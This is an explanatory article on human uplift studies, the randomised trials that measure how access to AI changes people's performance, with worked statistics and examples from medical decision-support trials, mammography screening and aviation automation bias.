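# Human uplift studies: measuring what AI assistance adds to novice and expert performance

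## What does a human uplift study measure?

A human uplift study measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers recruit participants, usually assign them at random to work with or without the AI, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Studies with random assignment are randomised controlled trials. The method comes from medicine, where researchers have used it for more than 75 years, and economists and psychologists have long used it too. Most recent uplift studies concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some look for benefits, such as faster programming. Others test whether a model would help an untrained person do something dangerous in biology or computer security, and AI companies and governments use those results when deciding how to release or regulate a model.

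Uplift is the change in human performance caused by access to AI, compared with a stated alternative. It can be zero or negative.

Developers more often test a model by itself on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Benchmarks are quick and repeatable, but someone has already written each question clearly for the model. A person with a real problem has to notice what matters, describe it, judge the reply and act on it, and can go wrong at any of these steps.

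*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared how well language models identify medical conditions on their own with how well people do when using them. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of medical problems, drawn from a set of ten, then named conditions that might be responsible and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the fourth group. The groups did not differ detectably on the course of action. Transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant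 condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, in part because users left out symptoms, and that users often left correct suggestions out of their answers. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them.

Those models are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a patient would get from a chatbot today. But the same gap appears with newer models. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher on a laboratory trial recounts that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet when 153 novices did eight weeks of basic laboratory work in the trial, access to language models had no significant effect on success across the three core tasks combined. One possible reason, according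 to the post, is that a trial measures the model's capability together with the participants' skill at using it. In this trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though a picture of a failed experiment might have helped the model to diagnose it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports large gains on work done at a computer. Novices with models outscored novices without them on seven of eight benchmarks, but the models alone frequently outscored the novices using them.

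There are three separate scores: the person alone, the person with the AI, and the AI alone. Uplift is the difference between the first two. The AI-alone score is a useful reference point, but uplift can't be calculated from it.

### One person, two outcomes

Suppose the task is to find and fix the errors in a household-budget spreadsheet within an hour. Each participant has two of what statisticians call potential outcomes: Y(1), her result with the AI, and Y(0), her result without it. Each result is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. The effect of AI access on her is Y(1) − Y(0), which is 1 if she succeeds only with the AI, 0 if the AI makes no difference, and −1 if she succeeds only without it.

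Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. If she tries the spreadsheet alone on Monday and with the AI on Tuesday, her practice on Monday biases the comparison. Researchers therefore cannot measure the effect on an individual, but they can estimate the average effect, which equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0). They can estimate those two averages from different groups of people, provided the groups are alike.

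Groups that form by choice are usually not alike. People who pick up an AI tool of their own accord may be more skilled or more motivated, and would have done better anyway. Random assignment breaks that link. If a coin decides who gets the AI, assignment has nothing to do with anyone's potential outcomes, so the people with the AI are, in expectation, a fair sample of everybody's Y(1), and the people without it a fair sample of everybody's Y(0):

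average result with AI − average result without AI = average Y(1) − average Y(0), in expectation.

The group with access to the AI is the treatment arm and the comparison group is the control arm. Hopewell and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the standard rules for reporting medical trials, stress that randomisation balances both the factors researchers know about and those they do not. This works only if the people enrolling participants cannot predict the next assignment; otherwise they may steer a promising recruit into one arm. Randomisation does not guarantee equal arms in any single trial, and with fewer than about 200 participants, luck alone can leave one arm noticeably stronger. To prevent this, researchers often randomise separately within each skill level.

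The same average effect can also come from different mixes of people helped and people harmed. Suppose 20% of people repair the spreadsheet without AI and 30% with it. The trial would give these results whether the AI helped 10 people in every 100 succeed and harmed nobody, or helped 25 succeed and misled 15 who would otherwise have succeeded.

The argument also assumes that one person's assignment does not affect another person's result, and that "access to the AI" means the same thing throughout the study. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 people with experience of running such studies, point out that language models make both the treatment and its alternative hard to define. Companies update their models in the middle of a study, and so much everyday software now includes AI that "without AI" is hard to arrange.

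### Fixing the question before the data arrive

The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. The estimator is the statistical method, and the estimate is the number that comes out, a distinction that *Interpreting the Estimand Framework From a Causal Inference Perspective* takes from drug regulation. International guidance for drug trials formalised the idea in 2019, and *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* lists the five parts a definition normally has. For the spreadsheet trial they might be:

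- the population: adults with no training in spreadsheets;
- the conditions compared: a named chatbot plus web search, against web search alone;
- the outcome: every error repaired within an hour;
- the summary measure: the difference between the two success rates;
- the treatment of later events that muddy the comparison, such as a participant who never opens the chatbot, or a control participant who consults one on a phone.

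What a study measures depends partly on whom the analysis counts. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they used the AI or finished, so it estimates the effect of offering access. A per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed the rules, which is appealing because it seems to isolate the effect of using the AI.

Suppose each arm has 100 people, and 60 of those offered the chatbot open it. Of these 60, 24 succeed, as do 6 of the 40 who ignore it. That makes 30 successes, against 20 in the control arm, so the intention-to-treat difference is 10 percentage points. A per-protocol comparison keeps only the 60 who opened the chatbot and compares their 40% success rate with the control arm's 20%, which doubles the apparent effect to 20 points. But the people who ignored the chatbot succeeded only 15% of the time, less than the control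 arm, which suggests that they were weaker to begin with. The per-protocol comparison drops them without dropping similar people from the control arm, so the groups it compares are no longer the randomised ones.

The effect of using the chatbot can be validly estimated if an unopened chatbot affects nobody and nobody in the control arm used one. The whole 10-point difference then comes from the 60% who opened it, so the average effect on them is 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 points. Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect. It may be more useful to someone worried about a determined misuser, who would use the chatbot. A company deciding whether to buy the chatbot for its staff may prefer the intention-to-treat figure, which accounts for staff who will ignore it.

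Pre-registration means depositing the study plan in a dated public registry before collecting data. The plan names the primary outcome, the one result by which the study will be judged. Pre-registration guards against changing that outcome later, as medical researchers have often done. Hopewell and colleagues cite a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols in which 62% of the reports had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome.

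Blinding means keeping people ignorant of who is in which arm. Participants in an uplift study cannot be blinded, since they can see whether they have a chatbot. Those in the control arm may become discouraged, or try harder to prove they can manage without one. Graders and analysts can usually be blinded, which matters most where grading involves judgment. A list of who knew what is more informative than the label "double-blind". A survey of trial authors found 18 different combinations of blinded groups among 200 medical trials that used the label.

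### One result, three numbers

In the earlier example with 100 participants per arm, 20 succeeded without AI and 30 succeeded with it. There are three common ways to compare the success rates.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% confidence interval | Value if AI has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 30% − 20% | 10 points | −2 to 22 points | 0 |
| Risk ratio | 30% ÷ 20% | 1.5 | 0.92 to 2.46 | 1 |
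| Odds ratio | (30/70) ÷ (20/80) | 1.71 | 0.89 to 3.29 | 1 |

("Risk" is a leftover from medicine, where the outcome is often death or illness. Here it means the chance of success.)

The interval for the risk difference comes from its standard error, a measure of how far chance would typically move the result if researchers repeated the trial with new people. For two success rates it is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = √0.0037 ≈ 0.061,

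or 6.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so 10 ± 12, or about −2 to 22. If researchers ran the trial many times, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true difference.

Two accurate descriptions of this trial can each mislead readers. The risk ratio supports saying that people with AI did 50% better, but that leaves out the uncertainty. It is also correct to say that the trial found no significant difference, because the interval includes zero and the P value (the probability of a gap at least this large if AI made no difference) is about 0.10, above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. But readers may then conclude that AI does nothing, when the data are equally compatible with a rise of 20 points. The interval is the least misleading short summary, and it shows that the trial was too small to settle whether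 AI helps.

Larger studies can detect smaller effects. Hopewell and colleagues use a trial comparing early and delayed treatment in newborns as a model of good reporting. In that trial, 31.9% of one group and 38.2% of the other died or still needed oxygen. The 6.3-point gap is smaller than the one in the spreadsheet example, but each group had more than 1,300 babies, so the interval runs from 2.7 to 9.9 points and excludes zero. Statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real, grows with the number of participants.

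A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a statement of which values were plausible before the trial, and updates it with the data. It produces a credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability, given the prior. Many readers mistakenly interpret confidence intervals this way. If the analyst treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand, the credible interval for the spreadsheet trial is again about −2 to 22 points, and the probability that the chatbot raises the success rate is about 95%. This sounds more encouraging than "not significant", although both results come from the same data.

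The odds ratio needs the most care. The odds of success are successes divided by failures, so 30 successes in 100 gives odds of 30 to 70. People with AI were 50% more likely to succeed, not 71% more likely, as the odds ratio of 1.71 might suggest. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but the gap between them grows as success becomes more common. Researchers still use odds ratios because standard regression methods produce them. Bean and colleagues report that the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among users of the models, with an interval from 1.45 to 2.13.

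Ratios also leave out the starting point. A rise from 2% to 3% and a rise from 40% to 60% are both 50% increases, but the first adds one success per hundred people and the second adds twenty. For this reason, the CONSORT guidelines recommend reporting both absolute and relative figures when the outcome is success or failure.

### Four kinds of validity

A precise estimate of the wrong quantity is not useful. Methodologists sort the ways a conclusion can be wrong into four kinds, following a textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell.

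Construct validity is the extent to which a study's treatment and measurements represent the things named in its conclusion. If the spreadsheet graders award marks for a written explanation of each repair, the treatment arm may score higher without repairing more errors, because a chatbot writes long, fluent explanations.

Internal validity concerns whether AI access, and nothing else, caused the difference between the arms. The threat specific to uplift studies is contamination, which occurs when people in the control arm secretly use AI. If a quarter of them do so and gain as much from it as the treatment arm does, the measured uplift will be 7.5 points when the true uplift is 10.

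External validity is how far a result carries over to other people, tasks, settings and AI systems. Carrying a result over to other AI systems is particularly difficult because they change quickly. METR notes in its post that four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, so the result already described older technology when it was published.

Statistical conclusion validity is the extent to which the data support the claimed effect and its size. A team that tests 12 outcomes in each of 4 subgroups has run 48 tests, and at the usual cut-off it should expect two or three "significant" results even if the AI has no effect. Repeated answers from one person are a less obvious problem. Bean and colleagues compared 600 responses per group, but each group had only 301 to 343 people, most of whom answered twice, and two answers from one person provide less information than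 one answer from each of two people. This hardly matters in that study, because the interval around 1.76 would widen only to about 1.3 to 2.3 even if every second answer had added nothing.

Strength in one kind does not make up for weakness in another. A flawlessly randomised trial with a badly chosen outcome gives what Kelly and colleagues (2026) call "a credible answer to the wrong question" in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

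### An attempt at common rules

Medicine has had agreed rules for reporting trials for decades. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, notes that AI evaluation has no such rules for uplift studies and refers researchers to the medical ones. Kelly and colleagues set out to fill this gap with a framework of five principles. Four are the validities, and the fifth is what they call transparency, repeatability and verification. The fifth has levels. Researchers first disclose what they did, then share data and materials, and then have an independent party confirm that the materials are complete. Finally, others test whether the finding holds up under reanalysis and in new studies. The more of these levels a study has completed, the stronger the claims researchers may make from it.

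There are 33 guidelines under the principles. Many are good practice from other fields. Those adapted to AI are to measure participants' familiarity with AI before assigning them, record how much each person actually used the model, give both arms the same interface apart from the AI, fix the model version, and look for harms such as over-reliance as well as gains. Intention-to-treat should be the primary analysis, with the effect on actual users as a supplementary check.

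The most immediately useful item is a template for stating a result. It covers the population and task, the kind of access, the size of the change with its interval, the outcome, the comparison, the period, and a limit on generalisation. For the invented trial, it would read roughly: "Among adults untrained in spreadsheets, the offer of this chatbot changed the share who repaired the budget file by 10 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 22), relative to web search alone, in a one-hour session. Further studies would have to show whether this holds for other people, tasks or models." The wording is awkward, but it rules out the claim that "AI makes people 50% better with spreadsheets". Kelly and colleagues suggest any claim that doesn't fit the template is probably an overreach.

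Their most demanding rule is a P value cut-off of 0.005, instead of 0.05, for new claims that AI caused something. They reason that early studies set precedents and that analysts in a young field can reach a false positive in many ways. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, a trial needs about 290 people per arm at the usual cut-off and about 490 at the stricter one. The median size of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees was 110 people in all. Taken literally, the rule would leave many real effects of moderate size undetected, and where the worry is dangerous misuse, a missed effect can do more harm than a false alarm. Reporting the confidence interval and the exact P value, which the guidelines also require, gives much of the same protection against false positives without making real effects harder to detect.

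Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has not been piloted or systematically reviewed by the wider field, and that there is no evidence so far that studies which follow it turn out better. They want expert review and pilot tests before anyone uses it to design studies or inform policy. For now, it is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a study than as a standard that a study must meet.

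### The trouble with the word "uplift"

Kelly and colleagues would also like researchers to stop using the word "uplift", at least as the main label. They argue that it implies improvement, and that a researcher who sets out to measure uplift may design and report the study as if improvement were the expected result. They prefer "treatment effect", which doesn't imply a direction, and would replace "human uplift study" with a description of the design, since the phrase doesn't show whether the study was randomised.

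Organisations also use "uplift" to mean different things. In the survey of usage by Kelly and colleagues, the research institute RAND applies the word to any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic uses it mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, without defining a method. OpenAI has seldom used the term, and then to mean the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. The phrase "no significant uplift" in two companies' documents may therefore refer to two different quantities.

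Paskov and colleagues concede that "uplift" is a misnomer but keep the term because people in AI policy have already settled on it. That seems practical, as long as writers use the word for a change in either direction. Bean and colleagues, for example, found negative uplift in naming medical conditions.

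## What have trials of medical decision support found?

Researchers have run controlled trials of computer advice for doctors since the 1970s. These trials are uplift studies, although they aren't usually called that. Clinical decision support software, which predates language models, compares a patient's record with rules written by experts and shows the doctor a reminder, a warning or a suggested dose.

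Garg, Adhikari and colleagues (2005) reviewed 100 such trials in *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance*. Of the 97 trials that measured what practitioners did, such as whether they ordered the right test, 62 (64%) reported an improvement. Improvement was most common with reminders about preventive care (16 of 21 trials) and least common with diagnostic systems (4 of 10). Of the 52 trials that measured patient outcomes, only 7 (13%) reported an improvement, and none found a benefit for a major outcome such as death.

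For these percentages, the reviewers counted a trial as a success if at least half of its outcomes improved by a statistically significant amount, so a small trial of a helpful system could easily count as a failure. Software succeeded in 74% of the trials run by its own developers and in 28% of the others. Developers may have given users better support, but they may also have judged outcomes generously or left failed trials unpublished. Only 18 of the trials were independent, so the true size of this gap is uncertain.

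Counting successes also does not measure the size of the improvements. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 trials with 1.2 million patients to measure how many more patients received the care that the software recommended. The average gain was 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the median control group, 39.4% of patients received the recommended care, so a typical system raised the share to about 45%. Thirty trials also recorded clinical endpoints, such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, and the median gain on those endpoints was 0.3 percentage points.

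The gains varied widely around the average. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 points or more, and one reported a gain of 62. Gains were 4.8 points larger with systems that required doctors to give a reason for declining the advice, and larger still in trials in children's medicine, but these features did not explain most of the variation.

### Why patients often gained little

Many of the systems that showed no improvement in patients' health may have helped a little, but the trials were too small to detect it. Suppose a reminder leads doctors to prescribe a preventive drug to 6 more patients in every 100, and the drug prevents a heart attack in 1 of every 20 people who take it. The reminder then prevents 0.3 heart attacks per 100 patients. If 10% of patients would otherwise have a heart attack, a trial would need about 155,000 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting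 the fall to 9.7%. The median trial in the review by Garg and colleagues had 488 patients in total.

Low statistical power is only part of the explanation. Some recommended care is only weakly connected with health, so delivering more of it changes little. Clinicians also ignore much of the advice. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) found that they took it up only 34.2% of the time, and that just 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported uptake. One cause is alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings after seeing too many. Kwan and colleagues add that hospitals often choose pop-ups because they are easy to install. A pop-up reminder about an antibiotic's approved uses does not address the worry of a doctor whose patient is getting worse.

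Trials in long-term illness have had somewhat better results. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, a review of trials published up to January 2010, found improved patient outcomes in 11 of the 36 trials that measured them. Most of those outcomes were indirect measures of health, such as laboratory values.

In these trials, decision support improved doctors' prescribing far more often than it improved patients' health. The choice of outcome therefore matters in uplift studies, because grading written answers or plans is like measuring prescribing rather than health.

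### Choosing whom to randomise

The simplest medical design randomises patients, so the same doctor has the software for some and not for others. This gives large, well-matched arms. But a doctor who learns something from the software will also use it with patients in the control arm, so the trial will understate the benefit. Randomising doctors instead of patients prevents this. Where doctors share patients or discuss cases with colleagues, researchers may randomise whole clinics.

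Trials that randomise doctors or clinics are called cluster-randomised trials, and they give less precise results for the same number of patients. One doctor's patients tend to have similar results, because the same person treated them all, so each additional patient adds less information than a patient of a new doctor would. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

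where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between doctors. Suppose 20 doctors see 50 patients each and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 1,000 patients provide as much information as 290 independent ones. If each doctor saw 500 patients instead, the 10,000 patients would be worth only about 385. Recruiting more doctors helps much more than recruiting more patients per doctor.

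Researchers who ignore clustering report confidence intervals that are too narrow. Kwan and colleagues found this error in 18 of 113 clustered trials. It is the same mistake as counting two answers from one participant as if they came from two people.

### Testing each doctor twice

In a reader study, a design common in radiology, each doctor judges cases both with and without the AI. Each doctor is compared with herself, which removes differences in skill between the arms. If doctors' scores with and without the AI have a correlation of 0.5, testing 25 doctors both ways is about as precise as assigning each of 100 doctors to one condition.

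A doctor who sees the same X-ray twice may remember it, so researchers leave a washout period, often several weeks, between the two sessions. They also randomise the order, with half the doctors starting with the AI and half without it, because otherwise practice or tiredness would favour one condition. Researchers can also avoid the memory problem by giving each doctor different cases in the two sessions, but this adds some noise because some cases are harder than others.

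A washout period helps people forget particular cases, but not a skill they have learned. If the AI keeps marking a part of the lung that a radiologist tends to overlook, and she starts checking it herself, her later readings without the AI will also be better. The study will then understate how much the AI helped her. Statisticians call this lingering effect carry-over. It limits the use of this design for chatbots, since a single session can teach a participant how to do the task.

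### Effects that change with use

Over time, people may get better at using a tool, come to trust it too much, or stop paying attention to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They define four effects, which are easiest to see with invented figures for four groups of doctors in the sixth month of a trial.

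| Tool in months 1 to 5 | Tool in month 6 | Correct diagnoses in month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| Yes | Yes | 74% |
| Yes | No | 66% |

The immediate effect is the gain for doctors who receive the tool for the first time (78 − 70 = 8 points). The habituation effect is the difference between doctors who have had the tool throughout and those first-time users (74 − 78 = −4 points). The two sum to the global effect of having the tool throughout rather than never, which is 4 points. The skilling effect is the difference that remains when the tool is taken away (66 − 70 = −4 points), so doctors have become worse at working alone. A trial that reported only the global effect would show a modest benefit, but not the fading gain or the lost skill.

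Randomising each decision separately can misestimate the tool's effect. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each patient, whether the doctor sees the tool's advice. By month six, each doctor has had half the usual exposure. If half the exposure causes half the change, doctors are right 76% of the time with the tool and 68% without it. The measured gain is 8 points, twice the true global effect, because exposure to the tool has also lowered accuracy in the comparison group.

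Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some doctors always have the tool, some never do, and the rest start or stop at staggered dates. It can estimate all four effects, but it needs many more doctors than a simple comparison of two groups. Their mathematics assumes an unchanging algorithm that gives one recommendation per decision, so it does not cover chatbots, though they argue that the same ideas apply.

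### Screening for breast cancer

The largest trial discussed here, MASAI, randomised 105,934 women in Swedish breast screening to standard screening or screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, software in the AI arm gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

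The primary outcome was interval cancer, meaning cancer that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next scheduled round or within two years of the last one. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. The AI arm would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than in the control arm. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI arm passed narrowly, since the upper end of the confidence interval was just below the limit of 1.20.

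That result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The news site ecancer nevertheless reported the 12% reduction as a finding. Non-inferiority was a sensible goal because the AI also saved work. *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that earlier analyses of the same trial found that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and that 29% more cancers were detected.

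Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared stayed at 98.5%. This rise is encouraging, but sensitivity goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, even if it misses just as many as before. Some of the additional cancers may also have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. Interval cancer is therefore the more informative outcome.

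MASAI also tested a way of organising work. It found that a screening programme can safely use fewer human readings with AI, but it does not show how much AI improves any individual radiologist's reading.

### A language model in working clinics

Most trials of language models in medicine have used written cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested one on real patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers, who train for three years and often see patients without a doctor present, run most consultations there. The tool, which used GPT-4o according to Michigan Public (2026), checked their notes as they typed and offered advice without being asked. Garg and colleagues had found that decision support systems succeeded in 73% of trials when they prompted users automatically and in 47% when users had to open them.

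The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers rather than patients, because an officer who used the tool for some patients would probably remember its advice when treating others. They enrolled 9,691 patients from April to July 2025. The primary outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI arm and 2.0% in the control arm. The adjusted odds ratio, however, was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the AI, although the interval includes 1, meaning no effect.

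The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because of how the patients were spread across clinics. Each clinic had only about six officers, so chance produced very uneven numbers. One clinic had 24 control patients and 329 in the AI arm, and another had 585 and 90. If the AI arm drew more of its patients from clinics where treatment fails more often, the raw comparison would hide a benefit. The adjusted analysis is the better guide because it allows for differences between clinics and officers. Its estimate is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more, so a small benefit remains possible but a large one is unlikely.

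The trial again found a gap between clinicians' work and patients' health. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations rated the notes in the AI arm higher. The odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high in that arm, as were the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Agweyu and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of better care, but correct antibiotic use and new diagnoses of high blood pressure did not differ detectably between the arms. A tool that reads and comments on clinicians' notes may improve their record-keeping more than the care they provide.

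The trial had two practical problems that are common in uplift studies. A software error briefly gave some control officers access to the AI, which contaminated the control group. The researchers also excluded 254 consultations from the main analysis because the wrong clinician, or more than one, may have handled them. They call this analysis intention-to-treat, but a strict intention-to-treat analysis would have kept those patients in their assigned arms. The exclusions were almost equal across the two arms (130 and 124), so they are unlikely to have changed the result much.

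Treatment failure was also rarer than the researchers had expected, which reduced the trial's power. Their simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in events such as hospitalisation or death would take more than 100,000 patients.

### When the model does better alone

The result of the best-known trial of doctors using a chatbot surprised its researchers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then a leading model, alongside their normal reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis.

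Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the interval excludes a large benefit to physicians but not a modest one.

Bean and colleagues found a similar gap among members of the public, and they cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. Researchers have offered several explanations, some better supported than others.

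In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the physicians may have asked GPT-4 poor questions. When GPT-4 worked alone, it received the full text of each case and instructions that the researchers had refined through repeated testing. The physicians had no such instructions, and 14 of the 50 had used ChatGPT at most once. Those who used it more than monthly gained 5 points from access and the rest gained nothing, but the confidence intervals are so wide (−7 to 16 for the frequent users) that the difference could easily be chance.

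Later trials by overlapping teams took up the question. *From Tool to Teammate* gave clinicians a custom version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions for working through a diagnosis with them, so the results depended less on their skill at prompting. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomised 92 physicians and tested decisions about treatment and care rather than diagnosis.

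There is more direct evidence that members of the public ask poor questions. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information, though in 7 of those the user supplied more later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the reply could be. Some of the problems came from the models. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

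In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models working alone named a relevant condition about 60 percentage points more often than their users did. Roughly 26 points of that gap arose because no relevant condition came up in the conversation, and 34 because users left out of their final answer a relevant condition that had come up. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those users listed in their final answers, so users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

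Clinicians in Kenya also did not always follow good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel considered their choice unjustified in 72%. Following the advice more often would not fully solve the problem, because some recommendations are harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review of 1,469 records from an earlier period in Kenyan clinics, found harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes.

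In a written case, someone has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and put them in order. The model's score on its own therefore doesn't reliably predict how it would do with a real patient, as Goh and colleagues acknowledge. But this cannot fully explain why physicians with GPT-4 scored below GPT-4 alone, since both had the same cases. The scoring may have contributed, because physicians earned points for writing out the findings for and against each of three diagnoses, which a language model does thoroughly without getting tired or running short of time. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how complete the answers were more than how good the judgment was.

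Bean and colleagues also replaced each participant with a second language model to help separate the user's part in the results from the chatbot's. The second model played the patient and consulted the same chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, so the chatbots could evidently support better answers than people got from them. However, the cases that were easy for simulated patients were not the ones that were easy for real people, so simulation cannot replace testing with people.

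There is good evidence of lost information and unused advice among the public, and of unused advice in the Kenyan clinics. For the physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues, these explanations remain guesses, because the trial did not measure why the physicians fell short of the model.

### What medical trials of AI have to report

CONSORT, the medical reporting standard described earlier, has a companion called SPIRIT for trial protocols. In 2020 an international group published extensions of both for trials of AI. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items for reports of finished trials, and SPIRIT-AI adds 15 for protocols. Most of the items address the same topics in both.

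Both guidelines require researchers to state what the AI is for, who is meant to use it and which version they tested. Researchers must describe how they obtained the input data, how they handled missing or poor data, and what expertise users needed. They must explain what the AI produced and how its output contributed to decisions. CONSORT-AI further requires an analysis of the AI's errors, or a reason for not doing one, and a statement of whether and how others can access the AI or its code.

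Nearly all of this applies to uplift studies, with some adaptation. A chatbot's input is whatever the participant types, so researchers can describe the input data by saving and analysing the transcripts. Without transcripts, Bean and colleagues could not have shown where correct answers were lost. The rule about missing data extends to technical failures. When a fault stopped two of the models from replying, Bean and colleagues replaced the 98 people affected and reported this. Their result therefore describes the effect of offering a chatbot that works, which is not quite the same as the effect of offering one that sometimes breaks down.

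The item on access suits studies of dangerous capabilities because it allows restrictions as long as researchers declare them. The main omission is that neither extension has an item on control participants who consult an AI of their own, because the group wrote both before chatbots were in common use. Researchers running an uplift study therefore have to record what people in the control arm actually used.

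## What happens when the advice is wrong?

The clinicians in the Kenyan trial often ignored good advice. People can also make the opposite mistake and follow bad advice. Aviation researchers were studying this problem decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

Human error contributes to many air accidents, so airlines and regulators brought in automation to reduce it. Computers took over navigation, fuel calculations and fault detection, and pilots spent more time watching displays. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) warned that people are poorly suited to monitoring. A reliable system fails so rarely that the person watching it loses focus.

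An early experiment suggested that automation could also lead pilots into errors they would otherwise have avoided. In 1992 Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire and gave some pilots an automated checklist that told them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots using it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a paper checklist.

Flight simulators suit this kind of research because the experimenter can introduce a failure without endangering anyone, give every pilot the same emergency, and know the right response in advance.

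### Omission, commission and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, including when the aid is wrong or silent. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. It can also lead to commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

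Both omission and commission errors can happen in the household-budget task. Suppose a chatbot lists three errors in the spreadsheet and misses a fourth. If a user would have found the fourth by herself but stops looking after the third, she makes an omission error. If the chatbot also lists a correct formula as an error and she changes it, she makes a commission error.

Automation bias is often confused with complacency, which means watching an automated system too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both. Complacency arises when people's other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A pilot who is busy on the radio and stops glancing at the autopilot is complacent. Automation bias concerns decisions made with an aid that gives warnings or advice. The two overlap, since someone who is not watching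 the instruments will also miss whatever the aid fails to flag.

People who follow wrong advice are not always careless. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that what looks like complacency often results from complicated decisions made under uncertainty. If an aid is nearly always right and checking takes time, it can be reasonable to check only some of its advice. People who do check can still follow wrong advice. Experiments on these commission errors suggest that some people check only part of the evidence, some notice evidence that contradicts the advice but discount it, and some look at that evidence without taking it in.

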